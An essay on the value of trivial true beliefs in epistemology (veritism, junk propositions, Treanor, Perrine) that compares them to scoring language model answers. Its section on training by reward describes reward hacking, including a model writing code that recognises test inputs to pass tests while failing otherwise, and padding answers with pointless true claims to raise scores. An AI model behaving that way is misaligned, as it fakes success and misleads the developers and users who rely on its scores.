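# Trivial truths and scores for accuracy: the junk-belief objection, retention weighting, and padding in language model answers

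## Valuing true belief, and rewarding true output

Many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, hold that true belief is what matters in thinking, and that evidence, careful reasoning and a good memory are worth having because they tend to leave people believing truths. If that is right, a person with more true beliefs seems to be doing better as a thinker than a person with fewer. Critics object that anyone could then improve their mind by learning trivia. A similar worry arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them partly by scoring their answers, and some scores depend on how many correct statements an answer contains, so an answer full of correct but pointless statements may outscore a short, useful one.

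### Belief, proposition and credence

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The word implies neither faith nor doubt, and a person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as people's beliefs that they have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. In another example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs. On the usual view, Kai believed it all along because the fact was stored in memory, ready for use. A count of someone's beliefs therefore includes far more than what they are thinking about at the moment.

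People believe propositions, and a proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so someone who accepts both sentences has only one belief about snow. A person could believe an unlimited number of propositions. Anyone who can add, for example, can come to believe that 245 + 382 = 627, and then go on to the next sum.

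Belief in this sense has no degrees. A person believes a proposition, disbelieves it, or withholds judgement, as most people do on whether a fair coin will land heads. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Elizabeth Jackson gives an example in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*. She believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but her credence is about 0.8 for the gym and above 0.999 for the sunrise. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is a credence above some threshold or a separate state of mind. The arithmetic below works on either view.

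### Epistemic value

True beliefs are useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of beliefs about local geography, which get people to work on time. Epistemic value is the value that a belief or other state of mind has from the standpoint of knowing and understanding, apart from its practical use. Candidates include true belief, justified belief, knowledge and understanding.

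A second distinction, independent of this one, is between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value if it brings about something else of value, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Cash has only instrumental value, since it is good only for what it buys. Health has both, since it lets people do other things they care about, and they would want it anyway. A true belief about when the library opens has instrumental epistemic value if it leads to other true beliefs. Most of the trouble with trivial truths starts with the separate question of whether such a belief also has some final epistemic value just by being true.

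The usual argument that true belief has final value appeals to curiosity. Stephen Grimm's *Epistemic Normativity* traces this argument through Alvin Goldman, William Alston and Michael Lynch. Goldman's example is that people want to know what killed the dinosaurs, although the answer would make no material difference to their lives. Lynch points to abstract mathematical conjectures, since knowing whether some of them are true would bring nobody closer to anything else they want. Stephen Stich grants that people value health, happiness and their children's welfare for their own sake, but denies that they value truth in the same way.

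The appeal to curiosity supports the claim that some true beliefs have final value. It gives much less support to the claim that all of them do, because people are not curious about everything. Grimm's example of something people are not curious about is the number of motes of dust on his desk. Lynch holds that even a truth like this has a little value of its own, which other concerns usually outweigh. Goldman and Alston limit the value to topics of interest.

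Veritism, a name that comes from Goldman, is the view that only true belief has basic epistemic value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* formulates it as the view that true belief is the only thing with final epistemic value and false belief the only thing with final epistemic disvalue. For credences, the corresponding good is accuracy, which increases as a credence in a truth gets closer to 1 or a credence in a falsehood gets closer to 0.

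Veritism is attractive because it can explain the rules of good thinking. For example, a veritist can say that people should respect the evidence because doing so tends to produce accurate beliefs. A philosopher who gives accuracy no special place may have to say that this rule has no further explanation. Veritists still value knowledge and justification, but as means to true belief or as compounds that contain it.

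### From what is good to what one ought to believe

Veritism implies nothing about what people ought to believe unless it is combined with another theory. The usual choice is epistemic consequentialism, the view that what one ought to believe depends on how much epistemic value believing it brings about.

Consequentialism is better known from ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks consequentialist theories into three steps: say what has final value, rank the options by how much of that value they lead to, and derive from the ranking what is right. A classical utilitarian says that pleasure is good and pain is bad, ranks actions by the total pleasure minus pain they produce, and concludes that an action is right if no alternative ranks above it. The simplest epistemic version replaces pleasure with true belief, pain with false belief, and actions with beliefs. No one has defended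 a version quite that simple, but the theories people do defend have the same structure.

Veritism fills in only the first of the three steps, so a philosopher can hold either of the two views without the other. Isaac Levi, for example, was a consequentialist of a sort but not a veritist. In his account of which hypothesis a scientist should accept, he valued both truth and what he called "relief from agnosticism", so accepting "X wins" is worth more than accepting "X or Y wins" if both are true. Without that second value, the safest policy would be to accept only statements such as "X wins or X does not win", which cannot be false but are useless.

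One can also care about truth and reject the consequentialist part. Similarly, two people may agree that honesty matters a great deal, while one concludes that she must not lie and the other that there should be as few lies as possible, even if he has to tell one to prevent five. The epistemic counterpart of the first position is that people owe the truth a certain respect but have no general duty to accumulate true beliefs. Kurt Sylvan's *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism* defends a view of this family, which he calls Epistemic Kantianism. Clayton Littlejohn's *The Right in the Good* rejects both veritism and consequentialism. He takes knowledge to be the fundamental epistemic good and denies that accuracy is a good that calls for promotion. A philosopher who dislikes the combined implications of veritism and consequentialism can therefore choose which to give up.

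Consequentialists also disagree about which consequences count. Suppose a student has strong evidence that she is a terrible student but believes she is a good one, stays in school because of that belief, and learns a great many truths as a result. Most people would still call her belief irrational at the time she held it. Richard Foley avoids approving of it by defining the goal as believing truths now and not believing falsehoods now. Levi likewise leaves the later effects of accepting a hypothesis out of his calculation. But under a theory confined to the present moment, how long a true belief lasts cannot count in its favor.

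### Two aims, and a score that combines them

So far "true belief" has covered both believing truths and avoiding errors. The philosopher William James argued in 1897 that these are different aims, and that people who weight them differently will end up with different opinions. For example, a person could avoid all errors by believing nothing, but would then have no true beliefs. Believing every proposition along with its denial would include every truth, but also an error for each one.

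The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) turns this into a score. Each true belief earns *R* points (for "right") and each false belief costs *W* points (for "wrong"), where both numbers are greater than zero. Withholding judgement earns nothing. The score for a whole set of beliefs is the sum, so two truths and a falsehood come to 2*R* − *W*. A person with credence *p* in a proposition can then work out what believing it is worth on average:

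expected score = *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*

Believing beats withholding when this figure is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*).

Suppose two people are each 65% sure, on the same evidence, that a shop is open on Sundays. One sets *R* at 2 and *W* at 3. For her, believing has an expected score of 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25, so she should believe that the shop is open. The other sets *R* at 1 and *W* at 2. His expected score is 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05, so he should withhold judgement. Both have read the evidence correctly, and they differ only in how bad they take an error to be compared with how good they take a truth to be.

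Even a heavy penalty for error would not keep a mind free of pointless beliefs. Suppose a very cautious person sets *R* at 1 and *W* at 1,000, and has a credence of 0.9999 in some dull proposition. Her expected score for believing it is 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, which is well above zero. The penalty discourages risky beliefs, and pointless beliefs are often the safest ones available. Stephen Maitzen wrote of the goal of maximising true beliefs and minimising false ones that "adding one more true belief surely counts as serving that goal".

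James's aims can be combined in ways other than a sum. Alston once described the goal as "a large body of beliefs with a favorable truth-falsity ratio". The word "large" matters because a person whose only belief is true has a perfect ratio. Scoring the output of language models involves the same choice between a total and a ratio.

### Training by reward

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next piece and picks one accordingly. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these numbers by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes later. The model produces one or more answers to a question, and each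 answer receives a number called the reward. The reward may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict what raters prefer, or from a program that checks the answer against a known solution.

The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose four answers to the same question receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. In one common method, the algorithm makes the choices that led to the 0.9 answer slightly more probable, makes those behind the two below-average answers slightly less probable, and leaves the probability of those behind the average answer roughly unchanged. Each adjustment is small, but over many thousands of questions, whatever tends to go with a high reward becomes common in the model's answers. This happens whether or not anybody intended it, because the algorithm uses only the reward.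 For example, answers get longer if longer ones happen to score better.

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its measured reward in training without doing what the designers of the reward wanted to encourage. For example, a developer who wants working code might set the reward as the share of tests that the code passes. A model can then earn the full reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but fails on everything else. The term does not imply that the model has a plan or wants the reward, since the adjustments described above are enough to produce the behaviour. Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted, which they often have not spelled out. Including twenty correct details may be a hack in reply to one question but just what the user needed in reply to another.

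Padding means adding true but pointless beliefs, claims or steps that raise a score without serving its purpose. A language model's reward is a stand-in for something else, such as a helpful answer, so padding can raise the reward without making the answer more helpful. But a strict veritist values true belief for its own sake. On this view, a person who collects trivial truths is not gaming the score, because she is getting what matters. Critics reply that something must then be wrong with the veritist account of what matters. Both cases raise the question of what happens when a score rises with each true item and the one being scored also chooses the items.

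## The objection from junk propositions

A junk proposition is a true proposition that seems not worth believing. Some are idle trivia, such as that the Great Bear Lake is the largest lake entirely in Canada. Others are long "or" statements, which philosophers call disjunctions, built from things a person already believes. Critics argue that anyone who combines veritism with consequentialism must require people to believe both sorts. The argument has three premises:

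1. Every true belief has some positive final epistemic value.
2. These values add up, so a set of beliefs is worth the sum of what its members are worth.
3. Out of all the sets of beliefs open to them, people ought to hold the one worth most.

Suppose a woman has just read the sentence about Great Bear Lake in a reliable atlas. She can take it in or turn the page without doing so. By premise 1, believing it is worth something, say 0.001 on a scale where an important true belief is worth 1. By premise 2, believing it would raise her total by 0.001, whatever else she believes. By premise 3, she ought to believe it. Any value above zero would lead to the same conclusion.

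The argument also assumes that she gives up nothing of equal epistemic value to gain the new belief. If learning about lakes kept her from learning chemistry, premise 3 would be a reason to learn chemistry instead. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities, because their cognitive resources are limited. That is a good reason not to spend an afternoon memorising lakes, but a weaker reason to ignore a fact that takes two seconds to read. However, one reply to the objection makes greater use of the limits of memory by tying a belief's value to how long the believer keeps it.

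### Unequal worth, junk and numerosity

Critics often treat three complaints as one, though they need different answers. One, made by Michael DePaul in 2001, is that veritism makes all true beliefs equally valuable when they plainly are not. Xingming Hu reconstructs the argument in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?* (2016). If only true belief has basic epistemic value, then two sets with the same number of true beliefs should be equally good. But one set might contain a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it, while the other contains beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through one's mind. DePaul suspects that most people would call the scientific set better.

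Hu also makes a more lopsided comparison, between the many millions of truths about how many commas are on each page of every book published since 1990 and the single truth that combustion needs oxygen. Hu judges the one belief about oxygen to be worth more than the whole set about commas.

DePaul compares sets of beliefs and makes no claim about which of them anyone should acquire, so his complaint doesn't depend on premise 3. A veritist might answer that truths about oxygen are worth far more than truths about commas. That answer would not refute the three-premise argument, because a truth about commas worth a millionth as much as one about oxygen still has some value.

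Ernest Sosa has an example that threatens premise 1. Someone at the beach scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. He now has a truth he lacked before, but Sosa finds it hard to see any value in his having it. If the value is zero and not just small, the argument for believing junk fails at premise 1.

Others besides Lynch defend the value of even these truths. Paul Horwich, quoted in *Why can't what is true be valuable?*, thinks that trivial truths seem worthless because finding them out often takes more effort than they are worth. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that no truth can be entirely pointless, because a perfect knower would know everything.

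In his MIT doctoral thesis, *The true, the good and the justified*, Félix-Antoine Gélineau (2025) tries to test Horwich's explanation by removing the practical reasons not to pursue trivial truths. He imagines being immortal, with no practical concerns and unlimited mental capacity. If trivial truths had final value, he argues, he ought to seek out the 323rd entry in an old phone book for Wichita, Kansas, and the number of grains of sand on a beach in Ipswich. He sees little to envy in such a life, and concludes that beliefs about these things have no final value.

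Gélineau also considers the reply that anyone who forms a belief about the phone book should prefer a true one. He points out that someone who has no use for a toaster but must have one should still prefer one that works, and that this preference is no reason to want a toaster.

The toaster comparison is convincing, but the thought experiment about immortality is less so. It assumes that someone with endless time ought to pursue whatever has final value. Gélineau himself argues later in the thesis that we need not seek as many instances as possible of some valuable things, such as friendship. A defender of trivial truths could likewise say that each has a little value, but that even an immortal need not pursue most of them.

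Chase Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, goes further than Sosa and Gélineau. He argues that every other intrinsic good is better than truth, and suggests the best explanation is that truth isn't an intrinsic good at all. If so, premise 1 is false of important beliefs as well as trivial ones.

The junk problem, by contrast, is about duty. The woman with the atlas does nothing wrong if she turns the page. A theory that implies otherwise is mistaken, even if the belief would have been worth a little to her. Sosa's examples bear on this complaint too. Discussing Sosa's work in *Truth and epistemology* (2013), Jeremy Fantl describes a dilemma for anyone who takes true belief to be the only fundamental epistemic value. The theory should explain why people evaluate beliefs as they do, without obliging anyone to form a belief about the first number on page 356 of the phone book.

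The numerosity problem is about quantity and would arise even without junk. If every page in a library contained something worth knowing, a reader who spent an hour there and went home would still pass up thousands of truths she could have learned. Under premise 3, each of these would count against her unless she was learning something at least as good instead. On the other hand, a rule requiring everyone to learn one fact about lakes each year would demand very little but would still require people to believe junk. A theory could therefore solve either problem without solving the other.

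### Ten beliefs and their disjunctions

Disjunctions raise both the junk problem and the numerosity problem. Suppose someone has ten true beliefs, including that copper conducts electricity and that the library opens at nine. A disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is true, so "copper conducts electricity or the library opens at nine" is also true, as is every other disjunction of two or more of the ten beliefs.

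To count them, note that each belief is either in a given disjunction or left out of it. That makes 2 × 2 × … × 2, ten times over, or 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible selections. One selection is empty and ten contain a single belief, which leaves

2<sup>10</sup> − 11 = 1,013 disjunctions.

The ten beliefs must be logically independent, meaning that each could be true or false whatever the others are. Otherwise some of the disjunctions would be equivalent to one another or to one of the original ten. Order does not matter, since "A or B" is equivalent to "B or A". Twenty independent beliefs give 1,048,555 disjunctions.

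A penalty for error does not discourage safe beliefs such as disjunctions, each of which is at least as probable as its most probable part. If the ten beliefs are probable enough to be worth holding, so are all 1,013 disjunctions. Suppose that a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 4, and that the person has a credence of 0.9 in each of the ten and treats them as independent. Each belief has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, for a total of 5 points. A disjunction of two of them is false only if both parts are false, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so its expected score is 0.99 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95. Longer disjunctions have expected scores even closer to 1. Together, the 1,013 disjunctions have an expected score of about 1,010, roughly two hundred times the total for the ten beliefs, although they contain no new information.

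### Whether people believe the disjunctions already

Perhaps the person has these 1,013 beliefs already. Philosophers call a belief tacit if the believer has never considered it or stored it in memory, but would agree to it at once because it obviously follows from something stored. Few people have ever asked themselves whether a week has fewer than 400 days, for example, but it is natural to say that they believed it all along. (Kai's belief about snails was not tacit in this sense, because he had read that very fact and remembered it.)

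Disjunctions are good candidates for tacit belief because a person can accept one with little thought, by recognising just one part as true. Someone who knows about copper will agree to a ten-part disjunction as soon as she reaches the part about copper, even if she has lost track of the rest. A ten-part "and" statement would be harder to accept, since she would have to check every part.

Hu points out that people often believe one thing without believing something that follows from it, and that how many truths a person believes is therefore a matter of psychology, not logic. This is a good reason not to credit people with every consequence of their beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic, for example, does not thereby believe every theorem. But we can still credit people with the consequences they would see immediately, which include most short disjunctions.

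If the disjunctions are tacit beliefs, nobody has to do anything to acquire them, so a requirement to believe them is harmless. This reply does not work for trivia, because the fact about Great Bear Lake does not follow from what the woman with the atlas already believes.

Counting tacit beliefs also makes DePaul's complaint worse. The person with ten independent beliefs would now have 1,023 true beliefs, all but ten of them disjunctions. Suppose she learns a trivial fact about Great Bear Lake. She gains that belief and its disjunctions with the others, which raises her total to 2,047. If each truth counts equally, this one fact adds more to her score than everything she believed before. An important fact of chemistry would add the same amount.

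A veritist could avoid this by saying that tacit beliefs are real beliefs but have no value of their own. She would then have to give up premise 1 as it stands, since it assigns some value to every true belief. Or she could keep premise 1 and reply to premise 2 by denying that the value of a disjunction adds to the value of its parts.

Suppose instead that the disjunctions are not beliefs until the person thinks of them. Premise 3 then requires her to form them, unless she has something better to think about. At five seconds each, forming the 1,013 disjunctions of ten beliefs would take her nearly an hour and a half, and forming those of twenty beliefs would take about two months without a break. Yet nobody thinks that a person who declines to do this is failing as a thinker.

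### Does valuing truth mean promoting it?

Premise 3 is stronger than consequentialism requires. Some consequentialists hold that an option need only be good enough. Scalar consequentialists rank options as better or worse and say nothing about obligation.

A scalar consequentialist can say that believing the fact about the lake would make the woman with the atlas slightly better off epistemically, but that she has no duty to believe it. This avoids the junk and numerosity problems, which both concern duties. It does not answer DePaul's objection, because a very large collection of comma truths still ranks above the truth about oxygen unless the theory also changes how it values or adds truths.

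Settling for "good enough" is less successful, as Jane Friedman argues in an example that Gélineau discusses. Someone looking for her water bottle glances at her desk and sees it. She could also learn that there is a yellow highlighter in the pencil jar, that the bottle is to the left of the computer mouse, and that a coffee cup is next to it. If she had to maximise, it would be wrong for her to learn only where the bottle is, and if she only had to learn enough, she would still have to take in some minimum. But people can look around a room without forming beliefs about most of what is there, and nobody faults them for it.

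A more radical reply rejects the idea behind both versions, that the right response to value is to produce more of it. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Selim Berker (2013) treats this idea as the core of the consequentialist outlook, which he calls teleology. For the teleologist, all value is "to be promoted".

Berker's own objection to teleology concerns trade-offs between beliefs. For example, an atheist scientist can get a research grant only by coming to believe in God, and the research would lead him to many new truths. The junk objection involves no such trade-off, since the beliefs it concerns are true and supported by the evidence, and their only fault is that they are pointless.

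Gélineau gives everyday examples of value that people need not promote. Friendship is valuable, but nobody has to make as many friends as possible. Politeness matters, but it does not require anyone to hold a door open for strangers all day. Beauty calls more for appreciation and preservation than for producing as many beautiful objects as possible. Pleasure may be different, since it seems odd to settle for less of it when more is available without giving anything up. Premise 3 assumes that truth is more like pleasure than friendship, but that needs an argument.

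Philosophers often respond that truth is valuable "from the epistemic point of view". Gélineau doubts that this settles anything. He imagines a Guild of Right Angle Appreciators whose members agree that right angles are valuable from the Guild's standpoint. They could still disagree about whether to create as many right angles as possible or merely to respect the existing ones, and what they agree on would not help them decide.

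Gélineau nevertheless keeps part of the teleological picture. He accepts that a belief is justified because the believer formed it in a way likely to lead to the truth. But he treats "epistemic value" as a placeholder for whatever justification is supposed to lead to, and denies that it names a good people must accumulate. On one version of this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process such as normal eyesight. The woman looking for her bottle therefore has a justified belief about where it is, regardless of how many other things she might have noticed.

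This answers the junk problem and the numerosity problem more directly than "good enough" does, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. A theory of which beliefs are justified gives no guidance on which questions to investigate, and Gélineau grants that it does not explain why people should care about having justified beliefs. People also sometimes have a duty to form beliefs. In one of his examples, a landlord named Paola skims the annual fire safety report on her building and forms no belief about whether the building is safe. It is unsafe, and she is at fault for not taking in what the report contained. Gélineau traces her duty to her responsibilities as a landlord. A neighbour with no responsibility for the building could skim the same report without being at fault.

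### A different use of trivial cases

Charles Côté-Bouchard (2017), in *Is Epistemic Normativity Value-Based?*, uses trivial matters to argue against basing the rules of good thinking on value at all. These rules seem to apply to everyone, whatever they want. On the view he opposes, they do because following them is necessarily good in some relevant sense. He argues that there are cases where following them isn't good in any such sense, including cases about completely trivial matters. He concludes that if the rules do bind people, their authority must come from something other than value.

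Suppose a man reads a phone number ending in 3 and, for no reason, believes that it ends in 7. He has made a mistake in reasoning even if nobody will ever call the number. According to the junk objection, veritism demands too many beliefs about such things. Côté-Bouchard objects that an appeal to value cannot explain why the man should follow the evidence about them. A veritist can block premise 1 by saying that trivial truths have no value, but she then loses the simplest explanation of what the man did wrong. If she says that they have a little value, she keeps that explanation but faces the junk objection again.

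Côté-Bouchard's target is the claim that following the rules is good in every case, so a veritist could reply that respecting evidence is a good general habit, that habits weaken if people make exceptions, and that this is enough to justify a rule covering phone numbers. Sosa takes a related view when he mainly evaluates the faculties that produce beliefs, rather than single beliefs. Good eyesight can be worth having even if much of what people see is of no interest. The difficulty with these replies is that the man's belief seems unreasonable in itself, even if his habits are excellent and this one lapse does them no harm.

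Gélineau responds by dividing the rules into two kinds. He explains some by how particular truths matter, as the condition of the building matters to Paola. He explains the others, which he calls basal norms, by what it takes for human belief-forming mechanisms to work properly, whether or not the truth in question has any value. The man with the phone number would violate a basal norm, since his evidence did not have its normal effect on his belief. The woman who turns the page of the atlas need not violate any norm, because a mind can work properly without storing every fact a person comes across.

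## Counting truths and adding them up

In the argument for believing junk, each true belief is worth something, and the values add up to a total. This assumes that there is a clear answer to how many truths a person believes, and that a sum is the right way to combine their values. A ratio or a sum with an upper limit would give quite different results.

### How much truth is in a sentence?

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012), Nick Treanor imagines an inquirer who must choose between two doors. The truth behind the first is that a certain grain of sand is so many millimetres from another, and the truth behind the second is that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An ideal inquirer would choose the truth about stars. Since there is exactly one truth behind each door, many philosophers infer that she must care about something besides truth,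 such as importance.

In another version of the example, one door hides the truth that a man named Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that Affan has a daughter and a son. The inquirer would prefer to learn about both children, but nobody would conclude that she wants anything other than truth, since she gets more of it that way. Someone might object that "Affan has a daughter and a son" combines two truths in one sentence. Treanor agrees, but replies that the sentences about sand and stars also combine several truths, only less obviously. The sentence about stars implies that stars form, that they form from clouds of molecular hydrogen, and that these clouds collapse. One could rewrite the sentence about sand as "x is a grain of sand, y is a grain of sand, and x is so many millimetres from y", which looks like three truths, or five if we add that x exists and that y exists.

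A sentence without the word "and" can still express several truths. Bertrand Russell thought that "Socrates is dead" combined "Socrates was alive" with "Socrates is not alive". Someone who knows that John is a bachelor knows more than someone who knows only that John is male, although the two sentences have the same form. German has a single word, *Anschlusstreffer*, for a goal that leaves the scoring team one behind, but a German who hears of such a goal learns as much as an English speaker who needs a whole clause to describe it. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs it takes to empty the bottle.

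Nobody has shown that the sentence about stars and the one about sand contain the same amount of truth, though none of this proves that the one about stars contains more. Until someone shows that the amounts are equal, the inquirer's choice is no evidence that she wants anything besides truth.

Timothy Perrine, in *A Puzzle about Epistemic Value and Steps Towards a Solution*, is sympathetic to this point but notes that the objection doesn't depend on comparing single sentences. DePaul, for example, compared whole sets of beliefs. The point also doesn't solve the junk problem, since even a little truth would be a gain.

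### What it is to know more

A veritist who says that trivial truths contain less truth should be able to explain what makes one amount of truth larger than another. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, argues against the obvious answer, which is that more truth means a greater number of truths.

Truths are hard to count partly because it is unclear what a single belief is. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that a person's beliefs might be more like a map than a list of sentences. If a map shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy, any piece of it that shows this will also show something else, such as that the two places are adjacent, or something about their shapes. A person who studies the map learns a good deal, but she may not gain any definite number of beliefs.

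Counting truths is also a problem if there are infinitely many of them. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor compares a tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland with the Encyclopedia Britannica, supposing that everything in both is true. The encyclopedia contains more truth, so it leaves less out. But if there are infinitely many truths, both leave out equally many. Similarly, removing 1 from the list 1, 2, 3, … leaves as many numbers as before, since each number in the old list can be paired with the next one up. The amount of truth missing therefore can't be the number of truths missing.

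Counting might still work for what a person knows, since that may be finite. To test this, Treanor imagines two brilliant people, Smith and Jones. Smith travels the world and comes to know everything in the 30-volume Encyclopedia Britannica. Jones spends his life in a windowless room with a tape measure, repeatedly pulling it out and memorising the reading. He knows, for example, that on pull number 25,234,344 it read around 43 inches. Jones works fast enough to learn at least one truth for every truth that Smith learns, however finely one divides them, yet Smith surely knows more.

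A defender of counting could answer that Jones knows just as much as Smith, but that his knowledge is unimportant. People would rate Smith higher under either explanation, so we can't use the example to tell which is right. Jones also creates the facts he learns, which might be reason enough to discount them. In *Research*, a summary of her work in progress, Jennifer Carr distinguishes discovering truths from creating them and denies that creating them has any positive epistemic value.

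Another version of the story is more convincing. Jones now has a name that refers to apples, but he learns only that they are not identical to this point on a line, or to that one, and so on for as many points as one likes. He did not create these facts. Smith reads about apples in the encyclopedia and learns far fewer truths about them, but Jones, for all he knows, could be an apple himself. Jones cannot tell apples from other things, and we can say so without calling any truth important.

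Treanor considers measuring knowledge by the possibilities it excludes. On this proposal, a person knows more if the most remote possibility she has not ruled out is closer to the actual world. Learning that there are electrons excludes possibilities very unlike the actual world, while learning that a shirt has an even number of threads excludes only possibilities that differ from it in some tiny respect.

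This measure would give no credit for disjunctions that follow from what someone already knows. Someone who knows that copper conducts electricity has already excluded every possibility in which "copper conducts electricity or the library opens at nine" is false, so she gains nothing by adding the disjunction. But the measure would also give no credit for many valuable truths. Mathematical truths hold in every possibility, so learning them would exclude nothing. If the facts of microphysics fix all the facts of chemistry and biology, someone who knew all the microphysics would gain nothing by studying either subject.

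Partly for these reasons, Treanor settles on similarity instead. On his view, a person knows more if her representation of the world, so far as it is knowledge, is more similar to the world. An incomplete representation can still be a good likeness. A painting of Genghis Khan doesn't show whom he loved or whether he ever tasted spearmint, but one painting can still portray him more faithfully than another. Someone who prefers important truths may therefore want only truth, just as a gold miner's preference for a rich vein over a speck of dust doesn't show that he wants something other than gold.

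Miners can weigh what they dig up, but there is no comparable scale for similarity, and Treanor admits that he has moved the problem without solving it. He also grants that his account needs overall similarity to be objective, meaning that it doesn't vary with people's interests, and that there are well-known arguments that it isn't. If the similarities that count depend on people's interests, importance has become part of the measure of truth. The account still has to explain why learning chemistry makes the microphysicist's picture more similar to the world, while learning a disjunction does not.

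Hu's objection to the argument about the two doors is that veritism concerns true beliefs, not true sentences. The sentence about sand may express five truths or fifty, but a given person might believe exactly five of them. We can then imagine another person with the same number of true beliefs on better subjects, which is all DePaul needs. This is a fair reply to an argument about sentences, but it assumes that a person has a definite number of beliefs, which Lewis's map gives some reason to doubt.

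Hu's comparison between commas and combustion doesn't require an exact count. Believing that oxygen is necessary for combustion may involve other beliefs, but they can't be as numerous as beliefs about the commas in millions of books. But the comparison is an objection only to measuring truth by number. On another measure, a larger number of truths can add up to less than a smaller number.

Hu raises a better objection in a footnote, where he asks what it could mean for one truth to "contain" others. If containing means implying, then every belief contains infinitely many truths, and even false beliefs contain some. "Paris is in Spain", for instance, implies that Paris is in Europe. If it means something else and nobody can work out how much a belief contains, a veritist has no grounds for claiming that important truths contain more. If someone can work it out, the veritist needs a theory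 of how, which Hu thinks would be very difficult to provide. Appealing to similarity avoids counting but doesn't supply that theory. Nobody has shown whether DePaul's two sets contain equal amounts of truth or the better set contains more.

### Joining beliefs with "and"

Counting gives odd results even where the number of beliefs seems clear. Suppose a woman has ten beliefs about a town, nine true and one false. At 1 point for each truth and −1 for each falsehood, she scores 8. If she joins all ten into one long belief, she scores −1, because an "and" statement is false if any part of it is false. Yet her view of the town hasn't changed. If all ten had been true, joining them would have lowered her score from 10 to 1. She could therefore raise her score by splitting her true beliefs as finely as possible. Developers who score a language model by splitting its answers into short claims also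 have to decide where to split them.

Perrine shows that the difficulty extends beyond this way of scoring. Three claims that each seem true are inconsistent: false beliefs are epistemically bad, a large set of beliefs can be good overall even if it includes a mistake, and merely joining beliefs doesn't change their value. The woman's ten beliefs are good overall, and she only joined them to form the long belief, so it should be good too. But the long belief is false, so it should be bad.

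The simplest solution is to deny that joining beliefs preserves their value. Perrine finds this unsatisfying without an explanation, and the most natural explanation is that joining adds risk. If the woman has a credence of 0.9 in each of the ten beliefs and treats them as independent, her credence in the long belief should be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so she can reasonably believe each part while declining to believe the whole. This gives her a reason not to form the long belief, but it doesn't explain why she would lose so much by forming it when she already holds every part.

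Perrine's own solution is to accept that some false beliefs are valuable. A complex belief gets its value from the parts that the person also believes. "Jupiter has a moon", for example, is part of "Jupiter has at least four moons". The long belief about the town has nine true parts and one false part, so it can be worth 8 points, the same as the separate beliefs. A part that occurs more than once counts only once. If A, B and C are all true and worth a point each, someone who believes "A and B" and "B and C" gets 3 points, not 4.

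This gives a veritist a new reply to DePaul, since a belief about a scientific theory may have many more true parts than a belief about a simple sum. It helps less with the commas, because millions of beliefs about commas have millions of parts in total. The rule against double counting also doesn't eliminate disjunctions. On this account, one proposition is part of another only if the other implies it. "Copper conducts electricity or the library opens at nine" implies neither half, so neither half is part of it. The disjunction isn't part of the belief about copper either, since Perrine denies that a disjunction is part of the statements it follows from. It therefore counts separately, and a veritist would need some further reason to give it no value.

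### Total, share and cap

Suppose, despite these doubts, that we have settled what counts as one truth, and that a person has ten true beliefs and two false ones. We could score her by the total, with 1 point for each truth and −1 for each falsehood, which gives 10 − 2 = 8. We could also score her by the share of her beliefs that are true, which is 10/12, or 83.3%. Or we could cap the total, so that she earns points for at most ten truths but still loses a point for every falsehood, which also gives 8.

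Suppose she now adds 100 trivial truths of which she is certain, or instead gives up everything except one belief of which she is certain. The table shows how her score changes in each case, and adds a different person who believes ten trivial truths and nothing else.

| Beliefs held | Total | Share true | Total with a cap of ten truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten truths and two falsehoods | 8 | 83.3% | 8 |
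| The same, plus 100 trivial truths | 108 | 98.2% | 8 |
| One certain truth | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Ten trivial truths | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Each trivial truth adds a full point to the total, so padding can raise it without limit. The share of her beliefs that are true also rises, but by less each time. The first trivial truth raises the share by about 1.3 percentage points, while one more after the hundredth would raise it by less than 0.02. Padding also makes her errors harder to see in the score. She is still wrong about the same two things, but the false share of her beliefs has fallen from 16.7% to 1.8%.

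As with Alston's ratio, a person can get a perfect share by believing very little. The woman would get one by giving up nine true beliefs along with her two false ones.

With the cap, padding adds nothing to her score once she has ten truths, and she gains nothing by giving them up. But an eleventh truth adds nothing either, even if it is very important. Below the limit, padding raises the score as much as before, so someone with three important truths could add seven trivial ones. A cap makes sense for a task with a natural size, such as naming the ten largest lakes in Canada, but it is hard to say what the natural size of a person's knowledge would be.

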